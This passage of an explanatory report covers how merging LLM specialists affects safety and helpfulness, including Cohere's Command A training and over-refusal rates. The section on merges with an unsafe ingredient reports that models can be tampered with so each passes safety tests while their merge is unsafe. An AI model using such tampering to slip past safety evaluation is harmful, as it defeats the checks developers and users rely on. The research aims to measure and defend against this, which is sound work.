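| Safety specialist | 64.4%; 64.8% | 68.2%; 75.0% |
| One model, 15% safety data | 56.6%; 67.4% | 54.7%; 71.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1%; 76.0% | 48.6%; 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2%; 72.6% | 57.8%; 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2%; 74.9% | 65.1%; 63.6% |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging specialists beats training one model on mixed data, by up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety, but those two figures come from different merges. The linear merge with the best general score was less safe than the mixed-data model, and the TIES merge with the best safety score lost 7.4 points in general performance. Only SLERP beat the mixed-data model on both measures at both stages. It had an advantage over linear merging because its blend of the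 two specialists varied by layer. The researchers also searched over merge settings but tried no mixture between 15% and 100% safety data.

General training with no safety data already removed about 40% of harmful answers, and the safety specialist removed more. The linear merge kept only about a third of that additional reduction after both fine-tuning and preference training, while SLERP kept 73% and 64%, respectively.

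Later results limit the conclusion further. On Llama 3, a model trained on the best data mixture that Yang, Jin and colleagues tested handled 92.1% of harmful requests safely and answered 50.1% of harmless ones. A weighted average of their specialists scored 90.9% and 50.1%. On Mistral, the mixture beat the plain average on both tests. Their own method, which separates and reweights the main directions of each specialist's changes, beat the mixture on both Mistral tests. On Llama, it answered many more harmless requests but scored about two points lower on safety. The earlier paper *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve this conflict between staying safe and answering harmless requests.

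Developers can also put safety data into every specialist. Aakanksha and colleagues trained one model per language, each with 15% safety data, and merged all six with TIES. Compared with one multilingual model, the merged model reduced harmful answers by up to 6.6 points more and had a general score up to 3.8 points higher. If all six models learned to refuse in similar ways, their shared changes would survive the merge.

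### Merges with an unsafe ingredient

A 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, cited by Choudhary and colleagues, found that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model less safe. MergeAlign shows that this isn't inevitable, since its merged models were much safer than its medical and financial specialists. The outcome probably depends on how large each model's changes are and how heavily the merge weights them.

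*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that someone can tamper with models so that each one passes safety tests but their merge is unsafe. A developer who merges models from outside sources therefore needs to run the safety tests on the merged model itself.

### Command A's safety specialist

Cohere trained its safety specialist to avoid both unsafe answers and needless refusals. The team divided the data into requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, including factual questions about sensitive topics and harmless prompts worded like dangerous ones. Supervised fine-tuning made the model safer more efficiently than preference training did, but preference training was crucial for limiting needless refusals. In the second round of specialist training, the team gave the two methods equal weight, using fine-tuning to reinforce safety and preference pairs to reinforce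 helpfulness.

Even so, Cohere reports that the largest improvement in responding safely and helpfully came from the polishing stage, after both merges, though its account of the safety training gives no scores from before and after that stage. Aakanksha and colleagues had found some support for training after merging. Preference training after a SLERP merge reduced harmful answers by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% for preference training before the merge, although the general score was four points lower.

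The finished Command A scored 70.4% for safety when used without special instructions. Its scores by category ranged from 61% on self-harm to 90% on violence and hate. It wrongly refused 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 7.1% of those in Cohere's own test. These scores also reflect polishing, so they don't show how much of the safety specialist's training survived the merges.
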